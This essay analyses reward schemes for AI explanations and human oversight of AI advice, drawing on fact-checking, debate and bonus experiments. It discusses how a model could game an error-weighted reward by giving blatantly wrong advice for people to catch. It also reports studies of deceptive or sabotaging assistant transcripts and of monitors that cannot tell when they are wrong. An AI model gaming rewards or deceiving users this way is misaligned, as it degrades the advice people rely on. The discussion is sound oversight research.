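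Schoeffer and colleagues applied the framework to an earlier experiment in which the AI was about 67% accurate. People who saw fixed explanations followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were right 61.5% of the time. They overrode right advice in 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice in only 4.1%. The paper counts this as overreliance because they followed a larger share of the advice than was correct, yet they would have been more accurate if they had followed all of it. This is a good reason not to treat "less reliance" as a goal. It is also a reason for caution about error-weighted rewards, because raising the weight on detection would push people like these to override more, when most of their overrides were mistakes.

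The framework includes a quality score, *Q*, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given adherence to 1 for the best. *Q* would make a poor reward because it ranks the suspicious doctor above the selective one. At middling levels of adherence, it equals the detection rate, which gives the suspicious doctor 0.85. When adherence is higher than the AI's accuracy, it equals the share of overrides that are correct, which gives the selective doctor 0.57. Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest the F-score, a weighted measure from information retrieval, in a version (F₀.₅) that treats following wrong advice as worse than rejecting right advice. It scores the selective doctor highest of the four behaviours, at 0.98, but always agreeing scores 0.96, so this measure has much the same weakness as plain accuracy.

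Their calculations also show that people can beat the AI by luck. Someone who makes ten decisions with a 70% accurate AI, and follows seven of its recommendations at random, has an 18.3% chance of doing better than it. Any count of people who beat the AI therefore needs to be compared with the number expected from luck alone.

### The case for plain accuracy

The plain reward has a strong defence. If every wrong decision does the same harm, and the AI will be as accurate in use as it was in training, then the clinic should maximise the number of correct decisions, and any other weighting gives up some of them. Detecting errors counts for little in the formula because the AI makes few errors. Agreement earns most of the points, but this isn't a flaw, because training responds to differences between explanations, and the selective doctor does score higher than the one who always agrees. Ling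 and Sheng make the same argument about classifiers, following Foster Provost, who pointed out that when both assumptions hold and one class is rare, always predicting the common class is often the right thing to do.

The defence depends on those assumptions, and the clinic has reason to doubt both. A missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy, and the AI may be less accurate than its developer believes, or become so when the clinic buys a new camera or starts seeing different patients. If *p* fell to 80% and the doctors' own rates stayed the same, the doctor who always agrees would drop to 80% accuracy and the selective doctor to 88.4%. The suspicious doctor would stay at 85%, because her accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. She overtakes the selective doctor once the AI is right less than about 73% of the time. Her behaviour therefore offers some protection if the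 AI gets worse, but a clinic that can measure *p* regularly would be giving up a lot of accuracy for it.

A more troubling objection is that the plain reward, even where it has the right target, may give a model almost no help in learning to reach it. Suppose a doctor cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and better explanations raise her sensitivity from 0 to 1. With errors this rare, she would still seldom be confident enough that a recommendation was wrong to reach the 50% threshold. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, her best policy under the plain reward gains about one correct decision in 10,000 over always agreeing. Under the balanced reward, the same improvement raises her best score from 0.50 to 0.69. Raising her sensitivity further, to the selective doctor's level, would add about one percentage point of accuracy. But a model that learns by small steps might never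 get that far, because the early steps produce gains too small to distinguish from noise.

Critics trained on unbalanced data can fail in a way similar to one Elkan describes in decision trees, an older kind of classifier. When one class is rare, a standard method of simplifying the tree often reduces it to a single rule that always predicts the common class.

### Taking the weights from real costs

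The most direct fix is to choose weights that reflect harm. If missing one of the AI's mistakes does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation, the weights are 10 and 1 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A doctor with the selective doctor's skill would then minimize harm by accepting about 91% of right advice and catching about 76% of wrong advice, even though her accuracy would be about 90%, five points below the AI's. With these weights, even the suspicious doctor does less total harm than the selective one.

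But in a clinic, the harm from a wrong decision rarely depends on whether the AI was right. Suppose a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy. When the AI recommends no biopsy, accepting wrong advice means missing a melanoma, and the 9% threshold is correct. When the AI recommends a biopsy, accepting wrong advice means a needless biopsy, and overriding right advice means a missed melanoma. The doctor should then override only if she is at least 91% sure that the AI is wrong. A flat weight of 10 on all AI-wrong cases would set the threshold at 9% for both recommendations, and would reward her for canceling biopsies on moles that were very probably cancerous. The developer should instead give 10 points for each melanoma she sends for biopsy and 1 for each harmless mole she leaves alone, whatever the AI recommended.

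Costs can also differ from case to case. For Elkan's bank, the loss from a fraud depends on the size of the payment. None of these thresholds accounts for the effort of checking, which changes what a doctor will do.

### A floor on acceptance

A developer who cannot put numbers on harm could instead set a minimum acceptance rate and reward detection only when that minimum is met. With a minimum of 0.98, the suspicious doctor fails, and the selective doctor does as well as someone of her skill can. The doctor who always agrees passes but gets no reward, because she detects nothing.

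The floor on how often a doctor accepts right advice has to be high when the AI is accurate. At *p* = 0.95, a doctor who accepts less than about 94.7% of right advice cannot match the AI even if she catches every mistake, because in 1,000 cases she rejects more than 50 correct recommendations and catches at most 50 wrong ones. Setting a floor also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody states it. For the selective doctor, accepting exactly 98% of right advice means overriding the AI when she thinks the chance it is wrong is at least about 30%. That makes sense if missing a mistake is a little over twice as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

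### Resetting the threshold after training

The developer could also use balanced weights while the model learns to detect errors, and correct the threshold afterwards. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities learned at one base rate into probabilities for another. Suppose a critic (a model that estimates the chance that the advice is wrong) is trained on equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, then used in a clinic where 5% are wrong. It will overstate the odds of an error by a factor of 19. An output of 50% then corresponds to a real chance of 5%, an output of 80% to about 17%, and an output of 95% to 50%. To apply the 10 to 1 costs, the clinic would override the advice when the critic's output was above about 66%.

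The correction assumes that the two sets of cases differ only in how common errors are. Planted errors may well violate this, since they can be easier to spot than the AI's own.

Elkan advised training on the data as they are and choosing the threshold from the costs, instead of rebalancing. Medical evidence supports this for ordinary classifiers. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without resampling to equal class sizes. They resampled by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or generating artificial rare ones. None of the three methods made the models better at ranking patients by risk, and all three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues,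 2022) reports earlier simulations in which balanced training led models to overestimate rare risks badly. Moving the threshold on an ordinary model improved sensitivity as much as balanced training did. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the resulting errors.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to explanations. A risk model learns from the true outcome of every case and produces a probability, so it can learn that a risk has risen from 2% to 8% even if the decision would be the same at either figure. A model rewarded for correct decisions gets no reward for such a gain in accuracy unless it changes someone's decision. The clinical results are therefore strong evidence against balanced training for a critic that reports probabilities, but weaker evidence against it for a model that writes explanations.

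Explanations have a further problem because the reader decides how likely an error must be before overriding the AI. If the doctor overrides only when she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right, the balanced reward encourages the model to make a 6% risk of error sound like 60%. A developer can easily rescale a critic's probabilities, but can't correct an alarming paragraph the same way. It would be safer to finish training with weights based on the actual harm from each kind of error, or to have the explanation state a probability that the developer can check and correct.

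### Subtracting the AI's own score

Another proposal is to pay people, or the model that advises them, only for what they add to the AI. The score for each case is 1 if the final decision is correct and 0 if not, minus 1 if the AI's advice was correct. For two options this gives:

- 0 for agreeing with the AI, whether it was right or wrong
- +1 for a correct override
- −1 for overriding right advice

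As long as the advice is fixed, the best behaviour is exactly the same as under the plain accuracy reward, even though always agreeing now earns nothing. Overriding earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average and agreeing earns 0, so overriding is better when *q* is above 50%. The average score is team accuracy minus *p*. The four doctors in the table score 0, +0.6, −10 and −90 percentage points, which ranks them in the same order as their accuracy. The general reason, given by Ling and Sheng, is that adding a constant to every outcome with the same true state changes no decision.

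Subtraction is still useful for reporting and for pay, because it shows whether the person contributed anything. In training it may make no difference. When a developer compares eight explanations of the same recommendation, subtracting the same number from all eight scores doesn't change how they compare. Reweighting does change training, by making some photographs count more than others. However, some training methods rescale the scores on each photograph to a common spread, which cancels any weight already applied. With those methods, the developer has to apply the weight after rescaling.

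### When the same model writes the advice

So far the AI's recommendations have been fixed, and the reward has affected only the explanations or the doctor. If one model writes both the advice and the explanation, it can change which cases count as AI-wrong, and it may get more reward by giving bad advice.

Suppose the model can identify the right decision on 950 of 1,000 moles. At first it recommends its best answer, the doctor always agrees, and the subtraction score is 0. Then it starts recommending the opposite, with explanations so obviously bad that she overrides every one. Her decisions are still 95% correct, but the advice is now right only 5% of the time, so the score rises to +90 points. Fixed weights of 10 and 1 give a similar result, with the average reward per mole rising from 0.95 to 9.5. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because both rewards are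 higher when the doctor overrides an obvious mistake than when she accepts a correct answer.

Recalculating the balanced weights as the AI's accuracy changes would block this trick, since (*a* + *d*)/2 is 0.50 before and after. It would not block a milder version. Suppose the AI works with the selective doctor and adds 150 blatant mistakes to its original 50. She catches all the blatant ones and half the originals, so her detection rate rises from 50% to 87.5% and the balanced score from 0.74 to 0.93. But the AI's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%, and she is no better at catching the original mistakes. The plain accuracy reward would not prevent this either, because team accuracy rises slightly, from 95.6% to 95.9%. This happens because she catches every blatant mistake but rejects 2% of correct advice.

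The simplest protection is to freeze the advice before training the explanations. If the developer wants to train both together, she can use a frozen earlier version's answers to decide which cases count as AI-wrong, so that the model cannot change the weights by getting worse. She can also add a separate reward for correct advice, but it must be large enough that a correct recommendation scores higher than an obvious mistake that the doctor catches. This requires more than 1 extra point under the subtraction score and more than 9 under weights of 10 and 1.

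## Experiments that score right and wrong AI answers separately

The way an AI presents its advice can raise the acceptance rate while lowering the detection rate, so overall accuracy may barely change. The clearest example is the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which used 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had already determined whether each sentence was accurate.

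The help came from an AI fact-checker that searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that answer. Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided crowd workers 75.1%.

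The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest, with at most 62% of its runs in agreement. The AI was right on 60.5% of them. One group of crowd workers had no help, and nine other groups each had a different form of help, ranging from bare search results to the AI's entire output, with warnings that the assistant could be misleading.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right (*a*) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (*d*) | Accuracy on all 280 |
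|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 84–86% | about 46% | about 70% |

The bottom row covers two displays, one with the AI's confidence score and one without. Jain and colleagues report the harm from the display with the score as a regression coefficient of −0.636. The row's 46% is an estimate from that coefficient, which nearly halves the odds of a correct answer and so lowers the probability from 61.5% to about 46%.

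The fuller displays raised accuracy by about 14 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. On the AI's mistakes, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right less than half the time, despite the warnings. The last column alone would make the displays look slightly helpful or at worst harmless, because it shows only 70% against 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

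Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm, but showing it with a confidence score, or with quotations and reasoning, did. Effects in the intermediate conditions were mostly in the same direction, and some were close to significant, so the results don't establish exactly which component causes the harm.

Quotations and search results were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Almost all of the gain came from sentences the AI had judged correctly. The small rise on its mistakes is well within chance, so there is no good evidence that the quotations helped people catch errors. Unlike any of the fuller displays, though, they helped in one group of cases without doing harm in the other, so an error-weighted reward would favour them.

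### When plain accuracy would choose the fuller display

Plain accuracy also favours the quotations on these 280 sentences, but only because the AI was wrong on so many of them. Take 85% as the fuller display's accuracy when the AI is right. It then beats quotations alone by 5.7 points on AI-right cases and loses to them by 18 points on AI-wrong cases. It comes out ahead overall when

5.7 × *p* > 18 × (1 − *p*),

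which is true once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. The exact figure could be anywhere from 73% to 79%, depending on where in the 84–86% range the display's accuracy lies.

This AI was right on 87.7% of the full set. At that accuracy, the same rates would give a decision accuracy of about 80% with the fuller display and 77% with the quotations, so a plain accuracy reward would train the model to show its verdicts. The balanced reward would still be higher for the quotations, by about 72 to 65, however accurate the AI was.

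The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because both sets of rates come from sentences that were hard for the AI, and people would probably behave differently on easier ones. But Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotations alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, which matches the direction of the calculated result.

### What happened when the raters improved

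In a later wave open to all previous participants, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences. The fullest display now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

That is roughly what one would expect if the display persuades people to give up their own judgment, because better raters have more correct judgments to give up. By this stage, overall accuracy alone showed the harm. Some of the change may reflect who came back rather than what they had learned, because the study did not follow a fixed group of people from one wave to the next.

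Either way, this is a problem for anyone who trains explanations on recorded human decisions. A developer who used decisions from the earlier wave would have rewarded a display that did not help later participants, and changing the weights on right and wrong advice would not have fixed that.

### Finding likely mistakes without knowing the answers

Choosing the sentences on which the AI was unsure raised the share of AI errors from about 12% to about 40%. In the accuracy formula, acceptance counted seven times as much as detection on the full set and only one and a half times as much on the selected one. This does some of the work of an error-weighted reward, and ranking the sentences by confidence requires no correct answers. (Jain and colleagues did use correct answers to decide where to put the cut-off, and they chose it on the same sentences they then reported on.)

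A clinic could do the same with moles by sending its doctors the photographs on which repeated runs of the AI disagree. It could identify these photographs without waiting for biopsy results.

Dividing the cases between the AI and people also improved accuracy. When the AI judged the cases where it was confident and unaided people judged the other 280 by majority vote, accuracy on the full set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people had quotations to help them, it was 91.3%.

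However, this selection leaves out more than half of the AI's mistakes. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set, and about 111 of them were among the 280 selected sentences. The AI made the other 125 or so with some confidence, which arguably makes them more dangerous. The selected sentences also differ from the rest in ways other than the AI's error rate, so an acceptance or detection rate measured on them may not hold elsewhere.

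Selecting cases by an AI's confidence fails when that confidence doesn't indicate whether its answers are right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* includes 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user or sabotaging its task. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious and was right 76.8% of the time. The researchers tried 19 measures of its confidence and 20 recalibrated versions, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. On one set of transcripts, SHADE-Arena, it was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident. Recalibration can't fix this because it only rescales confidence scores, which here contain almost no information about which answers are right. A developer who selected low-confidence transcripts for human review would do about as well to pick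 them at random.

### How many mistakes people are able to catch

A reward for overriding the AI can only help where somebody knows better than the AI, or could with assistance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measures how often that happens. Its 1,886 items come from nine sources and cover general knowledge, web research, long documents, difficult science questions and the deception transcripts. The researchers set aside one source on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right. On the 952 remaining test items, the model scored 68.9% and the majority vote of lay participants scored 49.9%.

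The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. Given the two accuracy figures, this means that only the AI was right on about 28% of items and both were wrong on about 22%. When only one was right, it was the AI three times out of four. Unaided people were right on about 29% of the items the AI got wrong.

So even someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the AI could have reached only 77.8% by choosing between their answers. The best practical rule, based on the confidence of both, reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 points above the AI alone, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. The 8.9% is the most people can gain by trusting themselves more often. A good explanation might add to that by leading someone to an answer that neither the person nor the AI had at the start, but this extra gain would have to come from the 22% of items both got wrong.

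Deception was the most promising area. On one set of transcripts, people tended to catch assistants that were manipulating users socially, for instance by steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI tended to catch technical threats such as suspicious links. Their mistakes hardly overlapped, so each could correct some of the other's. Unfortunately, the AI's confidence on these transcripts was no help in deciding when to ask a person.

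The study tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the items from each source where the model was least confident. The table gives individual participants' accuracy on the 122 items held back for testing. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the model's main answer, so the second answer was sometimes correct when the main one was wrong.

| | 46 items the AI got right | 76 items the AI got wrong | All 122 |
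|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points | 9.9 points |

People's accuracy rose ten points to match the AI's 37.7%, which is a success by that measure. But about two thirds of the gain came from items the AI had got right, even though those made up only 38% of the total.

The gain on the AI's mistakes was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so the help may still have been useful for catching them. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests the gain was 12 points larger when the AI was right, give or take 14, so the study doesn't firmly establish that people benefited more in those cases. The participants' behaviour strengthens the suspicion that they did. They adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the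 model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much.

When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. This figure is an estimate of *s* in the override formula, the chance that a person's replacement answer is correct. With *s* at 0.289, a plain accuracy reward makes overriding worthwhile only when the person is at least 78% sure that the AI is wrong. Making the reward for a correct override three and a half times as large would lower that threshold to 50%. This would lead people to override more often, but it would not give them the right answer.

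The balanced reward would not have exposed the problem either. It gives more weight to the rarer cases, which, among those selected for low confidence, were the ones the AI got right. The top two answers raised performance by 11.4 points on the balanced score, compared with 9.9 on the unweighted score. Reporting the two rates side by side exposes the problem whatever the mix of cases.

Whether the help worked seemed to depend on the item. People benefited when a suggestion made checking easier, for example by showing them what to look for in a long story. They did badly when the task was tedious, such as working through a nested logical expression, and they could accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing it. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and ignore the second, even when the second was correct.

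Another form of help shows that a method can have similar results on right and wrong advice without being useful. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, asked people about those it was unsure of, and assembled a final answer. Compared with unaided people, this changed accuracy by −7.7 points on items the AI had got right and +1.2 points on items it had got wrong, but neither change was significant. There was no sign of overreliance or of much benefit. The method failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. It divided one conversation, in which an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor had bad intentions.

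All of these participants were laypeople recruited online, and experts would presumably catch more mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from checking requests for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant fails to respond. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, yet reviewers with its help caught most of its mistakes. They also gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by relying on its incorrect ones. But that comparison depends on how often the AI was right, just as plain accuracy does, so the share of mistakes they caught is better evidence of real oversight.

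### One adviser or two

Instead of changing what a single AI shows, a developer can bring in another AI to argue against it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this setup, called debate, with one called consultancy. In consultancy, one AI argues for one of two possible answers, and a judge questions it and then decides. In debate, the judge hears one AI for each answer. The judges were also AI models, standing in for people.

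The advisers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. All these models are now several generations old. The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the advisers could read the article containing the answer, so the judge had to rely on the passages they quoted. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the advisers but was usually less capable.

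Kenton and colleagues scored consultancy in two ways. In the assigned version, the adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, so plain accuracy equals the balanced score, and a judge would get 50% by always agreeing with the adviser. In the open version, the adviser argued for the answer it would have given if asked directly. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. A judge would get the same percentages by always agreeing with it.

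The change in scoring altered how debate and consultancy ranked. With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. In the open version, where the adviser chose its answer, consultancy beat debate on the questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the two were roughly equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy did better with the weaker ones. Someone who looked only at plain accuracy in the open version would see no reason to use a second AI.

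The results look very different when split by whether the adviser had chosen correctly. Judges of a single adviser were highly accurate when it had chosen correctly and did badly when it had not. Debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. When the adviser is right 88% of the time, losing one point of accuracy on right answers cancels a gain of about seven points on wrong ones, so overall accuracy can easily hide a large improvement in detecting wrong answers.

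Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer without any help. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the advisers, debate was at best slightly better than no help, and for some judges it was worse. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy when the adviser was wrong may therefore have come from misleading the judge less.

Jain and colleagues found something similar with people. One of their nine forms of help was a simple debate, in which people saw two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. It caused no detectable overreliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% with no help, and people made less use of the AI when it was right. This was a weak version of debate because the model had not been trained to argue both sides. The display also had twice as much text as any other, so people may have stopped reading.

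### Assigned mistakes are easier to catch

The two versions of consultancy also show that a detection rate depends on where the mistakes come from. Judges did about equally well in both when the adviser argued for the right answer. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges did worse if the adviser had chosen that answer than if the researchers had assigned it.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the reason is the difficulty of the questions. When researchers assign wrong answers at random, the answers fall on easy questions as well as hard ones. On an easy question, a weak judge may already know the answer and reject the argument however good it is. An adviser that chooses its own answer is wrong mostly on questions that are hard for a strong model, and those are usually hard for a weaker judge too.

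The design makes this explanation fairly convincing. The researchers built the open version from the assigned conversations, keeping those in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own, so the instructions and the judges were the same. But models may also argue better for an answer they would have given anyway, and the design doesn't rule this out.

A doctor could well catch 80% of the errors inserted at random into an AI's recommendations but far fewer of the errors the AI makes itself. The same caution applies to any measure built on assigned falsehoods, including agent score difference. Assigned errors are still useful for comparing two procedures, unless one of them is especially good at catching easy errors.

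Kenton and colleagues also didn't train any model to persuade a judge. They only gave instructions to models whose developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things, which may have made them bad at lying. Neither adding rounds of argument nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. Both results are mildly discouraging for debate, but neither really tests what training would do.

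### Human judges with the same problem

People show a similar pattern to the model judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and chose each person's four so that it was right on exactly three. They told participants only that the model was usually right. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began.

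Overall, participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant benefit. But when the model's original answer was wrong, those who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. Unlike the model judges in debate, they showed no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. The researchers had not planned to analyze these cases separately, so the finding needs to be replicated.

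The group that saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they were less inclined to trust a model that was right three times out of four.

The study also shows that a detection rate can overstate how well people detect a model's errors. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant only had to agree. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192 cases, people drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from what it told them. A more consistent model would not give people those contradictions as clues.

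Plain accuracy can also hide the opposite problem, in which a team beats its AI without catching anything. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone, which the researchers partly credited to skilful cross-examination. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know the answer and defer to the model when they don't. This is sensible and raises team accuracy, but it gives no protection on questions the person knows nothing about, and it stops working as the model comes to know everything the person knows.

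Participants in the four-question experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up, which might explain the results. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a larger study with 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent up to about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

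Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the AI's answers. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers as they researched them, including the wrong ones.

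## Experiments that pay people to think for themselves or find rare cases

A bonus for working out the answer alone makes people accept an AI's advice much less often. The main experiment on such bonuses does not show that they make decisions more accurate, because its statistical tests overstate the evidence. In related psychology research on searches for rare targets, rewards and feedback reduce misses but often increase false alarms.

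### How large the bonus should be

In the model by Holstein and colleagues, the effort of working a case out, λ, biases people towards accepting the AI's advice, and the bonus is meant to offset that. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right on a case and P_H the person's chance of being right alone. With γ again the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one, on average

accepting the advice earns P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

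working alone earns P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ.

Comparing the two gives their rule for accepting the advice:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is the bias towards accepting. Now add a bonus θ for each correct answer that the person works out alone. Working alone earns an extra θ·P_H on average, so the condition becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The bias disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, with γ and β both 1 and λ at 0.1, that bonus is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. It raises the AI accuracy at which she defers from 75% to 80%, which matches her own accuracy. If the clinic doubles the bonus, this threshold rises to 85%, and she works alone even when the AI is slightly more accurate than she is. A clinic could easily overpay, because it cannot observe her effort directly and her accuracy varies from case to case.

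### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people recruited online, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose their own. The groups differed only in pay:

- No bonus: 6p for each correct answer.
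- Fixed bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had solved it alone.
- Targeted bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p if the participant had solved it alone and the AI's confidence was below 50%, which was true of half the images.

Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers. Wrong answers cost nothing, so β was zero in practice. The researchers chose ten images on which the AI did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which they did about equally well. The AI was right on about half of the 30 images.

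| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where they are about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
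| Accepted it where the AI beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer far less often, including on the images where the AI was better. Holstein and colleagues call this underreliance. But accuracy on those images was, if anything, higher with a bonus, presumably because many people who solved them alone reached the same answer as the AI. Not clicking "accept" is therefore not the same as rejecting correct advice, which would have lowered accuracy.

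The fixed bonus was probably too large. The researchers set it so that accepting every AI answer and solving every image alone would pay the same, assuming that each image took 20 seconds to solve and people would finish only 15 images. But people in that group finished 27 on average while accepting few of the AI's answers. Someone who solved 27 images alone and got half of them right would earn about 81p, compared with 45p for accepting the AI's answers on all 30.

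The fixed bonus also paid for work that people may not have done. In 45% of decisions under this bonus, people chose to solve the image alone and then gave the same answer as the AI. Some participants wrote that they did this for the money even when they agreed with the AI, but the 45% also includes people who looked at the image and honestly reached the same conclusion. The figure was 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus, where nobody had any reason to pretend. Honest matches would also have become more common under a bonus, because people were solving more of the images that the AI got right.

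### Why the accuracy results are weaker than they look

The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point (*d* = 0.09), or about a tenth of the usual spread between participants. Holstein and colleagues report a *t* value of 5.04 for this difference, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But for two groups of *n* people each, *t* is roughly *d* × √(*n*/2). With 60 people per group, that gives about 0.5, which is no evidence of an effect. A *t* of 5.04 would require about 6,700 people per group.

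The appendix suggests where the extra people came from. Because some participants finished fewer images than others, the researchers gave more weight to those whose scores they could measure more precisely. If *r* is a participant's accuracy, the weight is

images finished ÷ (*r* × (1 − *r*)).

Someone who finishes 25 images with 64% accuracy gets a weight of about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, which is very close to the group size that the *t* value implies, so the test appears to have treated the total weight as the number of people.

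The weights also distort the averages. For the acceptance figures, *r* is the share of images on which a person accepted the AI's answer, and the weight is largest for people near 0% or 100%. Someone who accepted one answer in 25 counts about six and a half times as much as someone who accepted half. People in the targeted group accepted 10.1% of answers on images with a bonus and 45.2% on images without one. Each kind made up half the images, so the group's overall rate should be about 28%, but the published rate is 19.9%. Accuracy has a similar discrepancy. The three sets of ten images average 68.1% for the targeted bonus and 64.2% for no bonus, so the gain could be nearer four points than one.

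Based on the published effect sizes and 60 people per group, the one-point overall gain has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the 7.4-point gain on images where people beat the AI has a margin of about 11. Either gain could be due to chance. A study would need about 250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 2,000 for the smaller. The fall in acceptance and the fall on images where the AI was better both remain statistically significant after the correction. The bonuses clearly changed how people worked, but it is not yet known whether the targeted one improved their decisions.

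With the targeted bonus, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the images that carried it and by 1.0 point on the others. Holstein and colleagues also argue that the bonus worked by directing effort, because only the first gain was significant, but the two gains barely differ. People in the targeted group also reported more mental effort and finished fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15 correct answers per person in five minutes for the targeted group, compared with 16 for no bonus and 17 for the fixed bonus, a difference that would matter in a clinic with a queue of patients.

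### Announcing a bonus and paying one afterwards

A label beside each eligible image showed the targeted bonus, which also gave people a hint about where to doubt the AI. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the hint. A fourth group that saw the same label without any payment would have helped separate the two.

How well a hint works depends on how the cases that get it are chosen. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, more than half of the AI's mistakes were outside the low-confidence group. A bonus tied to low confidence would have directed people away from those mistakes, and people may check even less when they see that a case has no bonus.

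A clinic could instead pay afterwards for each correct override, without announcing anything in advance. This gives no hint, and nobody can collect the payment by copying the AI. But the clinic has to learn the right answer, which it may do only for some cases. If the doctor orders a biopsy the AI advised against, the laboratory result shows who was right, but if she cancels one the AI recommended, there may never be a result. Paying only on known results would therefore reward her for ordering biopsies, but rarely for correctly cancelling them. Holstein and colleagues' bonus also pays only for correct work, but a clinic can decide which cases qualify for it without knowing the right answer.

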